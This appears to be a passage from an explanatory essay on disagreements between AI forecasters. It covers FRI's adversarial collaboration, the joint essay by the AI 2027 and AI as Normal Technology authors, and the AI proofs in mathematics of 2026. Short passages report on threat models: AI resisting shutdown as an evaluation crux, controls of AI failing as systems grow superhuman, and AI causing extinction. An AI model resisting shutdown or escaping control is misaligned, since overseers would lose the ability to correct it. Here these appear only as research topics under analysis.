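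Most of the cruxes won't be settled until 2030, and the answers to some would change few minds. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or a Millennium Prize problem. The median skeptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, but neither group thought it mattered much. If AI did or didn't solve such a problem, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% or about 24%, respectively, and the skeptics' was 0.12% or 0.10%.

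The METR crux matters more, but the Claude incidents of 2026 don't meet it. Evaluators would have to find all three abilities, and Anthropic reported no resistance to shutdown in its assessment.

### Forty per cent and thirty per cent

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group's median probability that at least one of these outcomes would occur was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. Although these medians are close, the figures for shorter periods don't support the conclusion that the two sides had mostly agreed all along and that the definition of "existential catastrophe" had hidden their agreement.

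| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of the wider bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of them by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals, because the median of a sum need not be the sum of the medians.)

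The first and third rows both stop at 2100, so comparing them isolates the effect of the definition. With the wider definition, the concerned group's figure is about five times the skeptics' instead of more than 160 times, which shows that many skeptics who rule out extinction this century still think AI could do terrible damage. But the gap between the groups grows from about 20 percentage points to about 27.

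The groups' answers are closer in the last row mainly because the question is different. Skeptics put most of their probability after 2100, while the concerned group puts nearly all of its probability before then. Similarly, two engineers might agree that a bridge will probably collapse within 300 years, but only the one who thinks it will probably collapse this winter would close it immediately.

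The totals can also hide disagreement about which outcome to expect. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the skeptics' was 0.02%. But skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that caused a large drop in well-being, compared with 2% for the concerned group. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears misery under an AI-assisted dictatorship can both say that AI has a 30% chance of ending badly. Their agreement is partly verbal, which is the problem Chalmers warned about.

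Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with median probabilities of 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. But they disagreed widely when FRI asked what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering "never".

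The skeptics had substantive reasons for the delay. They thought the last few per cent of tasks might need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. But some of the 405 years may reflect a verbal disagreement. One reader asked whether AI would have displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that faithfully served their interests, or if people slowly turned themselves into AIs. Some skeptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which they thought didn't fit the questions well.

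### Looking for better questions

Cruxes about 2030 may explain so little because the participants chose the wrong ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested another way of finding cruxes. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee named events that would change their probability of extinction from AI, and later events that would matter if the first ones happened, forming a branching tree. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their own minds.

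They then compared a selection of the questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers due in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It was about 6% as informative as an oracle. The most informative popular question reached 0.28%, and a well-known bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test reached 0.27%.

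One of the new questions is a good example of how to replace a contested phrase. Instead of asking whether "AI takes power from people," which could mean many things, McCaslin and colleagues ask whether any of several specific events will happen in some country by 2030. For example, AI systems might freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. People could still disagree about whether an AI or the official who installed it had frozen the assets, but they would have much less to argue about.

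The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the eight raters were relatively skeptical, and the study gives some evidence that experts prefer different questions. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts also wanted to know how capable AI had become and whether anyone had aligned it. Second, the popular questions were easy to outperform, since people often forecast things simply because they find them interesting.

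Even FRI defined the outcome differently in the two studies. In this study, AI causes extinction if it helps bring the population below 5,000 at any time before 2100. If 4,000 people survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth, that would count here but not in the adversarial collaboration. If half a million people lived on for a million years without recovering, that would count in the adversarial collaboration but not here. The difference probably has little effect on anyone's forecast, but it means the two studies' percentages are not strictly comparable.

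### Which side has predicted better?

A simpler way to choose between the two sides would be to trust whichever has predicted AI better so far. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, and FRI checked the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). This table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
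|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Most of the skeptics of 2023 were superforecasters, so this counts against them, at least on how fast AI improves. AI's result at the Olympiad, on which Yudkowsky and Christiano had also bet, surprised nearly everyone.

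But across all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple forecast that nothing would change. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

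The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This is evidence against the claim that good forecasters have already settled the matter. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the accuracy scores also cover hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and someone who judges energy costs poorly could still judge language models very well.

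More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Naming a judge allows the question to be settled even though people disagree about what "AGI" means, but it also required forecasters to predict how Bostrom would use the word as well as how AI would progress.

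### Do opponents in other fields change their minds?

The AI project might have failed to bring participants' views closer because of its subject, or because adversarial collaborations rarely do. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers too complicated to put in either group. One said that people don't change their minds much but do become a little more open-minded.

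Their accounts of who had changed are a little suspicious. No one said that the results favoured the other side, while five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. The survey probably makes the method look better than it is, because it relied on participants' memories and Isch and colleagues heard from nobody who had abandoned a collaboration. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations, and most thought it had produced better work than their other projects.

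By comparison, 15 of the 22 people in the AI project changed their forecasts for reasons other than correcting a typing mistake, but most of the changes were small and not all in the same direction. Isch and colleagues might never have heard about a scholar's move from 0.10% to 0.12%. The AI results therefore look fairly ordinary for this method, except that FRI recorded the forecasts before and after.

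Isch and colleagues also say that some scientific conflicts are illusions, because researchers use the same word for different things and never clarify what they disagree about. Designing an experiment together exposes this confusion early, since both sides have to agree on what to measure. One participant recalled that the two teams first discovered they had defined their variables differently. FRI's participants had a definition from the start, so their project could reveal such confusions only in the cruxes.

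They also had no experiment to run. Two psychologists who disagree about memory can test volunteers together, but nobody can yet observe what will happen by 2100. FRI had to settle for events by 2030 that both sides could forecast, and those events may have little to do with why the two sides disagree. The same problem arises in fields that do have experiments. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from an adversarial collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that the search for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to compromises. The chosen test may concern a side issue that none of the theories was designed to explain.

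## What did the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology find they agreed on?

Opponents can also write an essay together instead of running a study. In April 2025, "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" gave opposing accounts of where AI was heading. By November, the two groups behind them had written a joint essay listing eleven points of agreement.

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. As Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) describe it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, AI takes over all programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The three men expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, perhaps with nanofactories and swarms of satellites that collect a star's energy. When they published the scenario, their forecasts were later than its title suggests. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually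 everything people can was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the other view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new tools, however fast the tools improve. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects depend on what people do with it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it, so someone who rejects the sentence could be rejecting any of the three. Kokotajlo could accept most of the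 description and reject the prediction and the prescription.

Many readers took the word "normal" to mean "nothing to see here". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that showed what they were arguing against.

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two groups together and, based on his conversations with them, wrote the first draft of Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The others rewrote it until it represented their views.

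### Fixing "strong AGI"

The joint essay attributes "substantial confusion" to different meanings of "strong AGI", so it defines the term. A strong AGI can learn, adapt, handle new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with copies of itself or other AIs at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. This is a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI that companies use.

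With that settled, both sides accepted that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will not be one if somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Put without the word "normal", this means that until strong AGI exists, people who lose a task to AI will probably be able to switch to another, and industries will hand over work slowly. Once strong AGI is deployed, people would have nothing to switch to, because AI would learn the new tasks better too.

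The argument over a label thus became one over whether and when anyone will build such machines. At the time of the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least another 50 years, which rules out strong AGI before about 2075.

Nobody had to change a forecast to reach this agreement, and the second claim is nearly true by definition. It was still worth writing down because skeptics often cite the slow adoption of AI as evidence against *AI 2027*. Both sides expect slow adoption until strong AGI arrives, so slow adoption before then isn't evidence for one side over the other.

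Strong AGI is also only an approximate boundary between normal and abnormal AI. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team says AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might still apply if strong AGI arrives gradually. Two months before the joint essay, they had also written that they weren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, though the joint essay more or less does this.

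### What the definition left open

Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, while *AI 2027* treats it as something a company could build in a lab. Suppose a model passes every written and simulated test for air traffic controllers. One person says it can already do the job and lacks only permission and equipment. Another says it can't do the job until it works in a real control tower, where it will have much to learn. They agree about what the model has done so far, so their disagreement about whether it can do the job is verbal. But if one expects it to be running the tower within a month and the other within twenty years, they also disagree about machines and institutions.

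They also disagree about how far AI can improve itself. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world feedback will limit the pace, and that an AI can't remove this limit by redesigning itself.

The word "fully" matters because automating most of AI research can speed it up far less than automating all of it. A reader of the joint essay asked what would happen if AI did 60–70% of AI research and people still supplied the creative ideas. In the simplest model, AI does its share instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes about 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3) if AI does 70% of the work, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99%. Both sides can therefore accept that partial automation has limited effects and still disagree about the last few per cent. A better AI can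 take over that remainder if it consists of thinking, but may not be able to speed it up if it consists of waiting to see how a product works in thousands of hospitals.

Their disagreement about benchmarks is narrower. All five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on every capability test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cited for their 2025 models. None would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests are a poor measure of the work they are supposed to represent. The other three, who wrote *AI 2027*, think the gap between the tests and the work is smaller, and they treat some tests of research skill as important evidence of how soon AI research will be automated.

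All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* expects such controls to help with weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Evidence from current models can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the controls to help with those models.

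### Policies that both sides support

The joint essay recommends that:

- researchers keep working on alignment, and everyone treat every AI system as possibly misaligned;
- nobody give current AIs autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions;
- the law require leading developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors test models during and after training;
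- governments protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers, and hire people who understand the technology;
- useful AI products spread through the economy, partly so that defenders can use them against cyberattacks;
- governments watch for a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one.

The last item is the most surprising, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect an intelligence explosion. They signed because rapid progress in secret would be dangerous even if it stopped well short of superintelligence.

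The two sides are much closer on these policies than on their forecasts, but the list doesn't include a pause in AI development. "AI as Normal Technology" had argued that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. A person has reason to accept that risk if they think strong AGI is five years away, but not if they think it is fifty years away.

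### A shared forecast meets the mathematicians

All five authors also predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably still look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AIs would "not be able to independently discover new science".

On 6 October 2026, eleven months later, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent produced almost every one from a single prompt. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report these figures and place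 at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this means the permanent, a formula on an n-by-n table of numbers, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, a very similar formula. Researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

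Whether the shared forecast has already failed depends on what "independently discover new science" means.

| Possible meaning | What the proofs of autumn 2026 show |
|---|---|
| Solve an important open problem with no help after the prompt | AI did this more than two years before 2029 |
| Choose which problems are worth solving | People posed the problems |
| Explain the result so that others can build on it | People are still doing much of this work |
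| Find something out by experiment | Nothing, since proofs need no experiments |

A defender of the forecast has some good evidence for the stricter meanings. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results. When Leech and colleagues examined the October results, OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of them, so it was hard to tell how much guidance the other prompts contained. OpenAI also called a later batch of manuscripts "raw research data" (quoted in Reece's *AI-assisted science*, 2026) and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The Riemann proof at first ran to 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut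 it to 76,000 lines, but that is still a lot to read.

These points show that people remain useful, but the forecast, as most readers would have understood it, was still wrong about mathematics. If a doctoral student proved a famous conjecture that her supervisor had suggested, we would say that she had discovered the proof herself, even if the supervisor later helped to explain it. Replying that mathematics isn't science would be an argument about a word, and nothing in the essay suggests that the forecast excluded mathematics. The practical value of the results is a separate question. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for the October results but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

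The two groups could have made the same mistake in a forecast they agreed on, because they were watching the same AI systems and both expected any dramatic changes to come after 2029. The authors also never said what would count as an independent discovery, so they may have been agreeing to different things.

### What each side made of 2026

Both sides published new assessments on 10 November 2026, after the October results but before the VP ≠ VNP proofs.

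Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, give the *AI 2027* side's view in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Those at the upper end of that range can no longer hold the shared forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

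Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic rather than the proofs. According to *Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng, METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. That extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of it is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

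This is a big change to base on one report. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, it described the 80% as a guess, and the public version omits the evidence that growth in training computation can't explain the speed-up. The group's dates had also moved in the opposite direction in 2025. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was advancing on measurable tasks at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they revised to 75% in July. Now they say AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the earlier comparison uses test scores and similar figures since 2025, and the later one uses how much AI is speeding up research today.

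Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. They had AI agents write research papers about AI, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

Most of the tests in METR's score have clear goals and checkable answers, and so does a proof in Lean. Both sides could therefore accept METR's figures and the reviewers' verdict, and still disagree about whether skill at checkable tasks will soon carry over to the rest of research. This is their old disagreement about benchmarks, but one side now has better evidence. The October problems weren't exam questions with known answers, so a model that solves them is doing part of a researcher's real job. The rejected papers show that models still can't do another part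 of that job, but not how long this will last.

Narayanan's position on self-improvement has also shifted, at least in wording. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, and that self-improvement was not a crux for them. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, so he has conceded less than the phrase suggests. But a discovery about self-improvement could now presumably change his mind, which makes self-improvement much more like a crux.

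The two groups' policy proposals have moved further apart. Lifland and colleagues call it incredibly urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation, STABL, to study what holds back AI's effects and to help institutions adapt. They accept that slowing down can give society more time, but they want policy to become centred on resilience, society's ability to withstand what goes wrong.

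The joint essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show in advance which of the two futures was coming. A year later, each side put forward its own measurements. Kapoor and colleagues proposed open-ended evaluations, and Lifland and colleagues adjusted a forecasting model to fit METR's estimates. A joint metric would be more useful now than in 2025. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. If they still expect that, the two sides have found the near-term disagreement that participants in the workshop were looking for. They would need a better test than "superhuman AI researcher", though, because no company will have to choose between its AIs and the best human researchers in the world.

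### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor say it is "surprisingly hard" to find a position between theirs and *AI 2027*. They see each as a coherent account of what causes technology to change society, and think a person who borrows from both risks contradicting themselves. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

They are right that one can't average the two views. If one doctor says a lump is harmless and another says it needs surgery tomorrow, nobody should settle on a partial operation next month. But their own guide says that their arguments about the economy and their arguments about safety hardly overlap, so someone can coherently accept one set and not the other. That person might expect AI to take decades to change most jobs and still think that nobody will be able to control the most advanced systems without aligning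 them.

The guide also gives an example of the two sides misunderstanding each other. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution to have brought human brains to the limit of forecasting ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with what trained teams can do with their tools, which may include AI. Both his point about brains and their prediction could be true, so this part of the disagreement was verbal.

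The November essay replaces the spectrum between the two camps with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential against how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes. They place many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, high on the first and low on the second. The chart is fairer than a spectrum to people who expect both powerful AI and slow change, but less fair to the *AI 2027* authors if they are among those critics, because they had agreed in writing that the obstacles matter until strong AGI arrives.

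RAND, an American policy research institute, has looked for common ground in what people want rather than in what they expect. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way of living with AI that leaves people "meaningful agency", and enough security among rival powers for anyone to build such an arrangement. Both sides of the joint essay could probably agree with that, but they would disagree about how to achieve it, since Lifland wants a pause and Narayanan thinks people can keep control of AI through how they deploy it.

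RAND's centre for the subject says it wants to move "beyond definitional disagreements", but its own earlier work shows why that is difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting lead wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. People could also define "meaningful agency" differently. One official might think people have it as long as they can switch an AI off, while another might think they lose it once they no longer understand the decisions they are approving.
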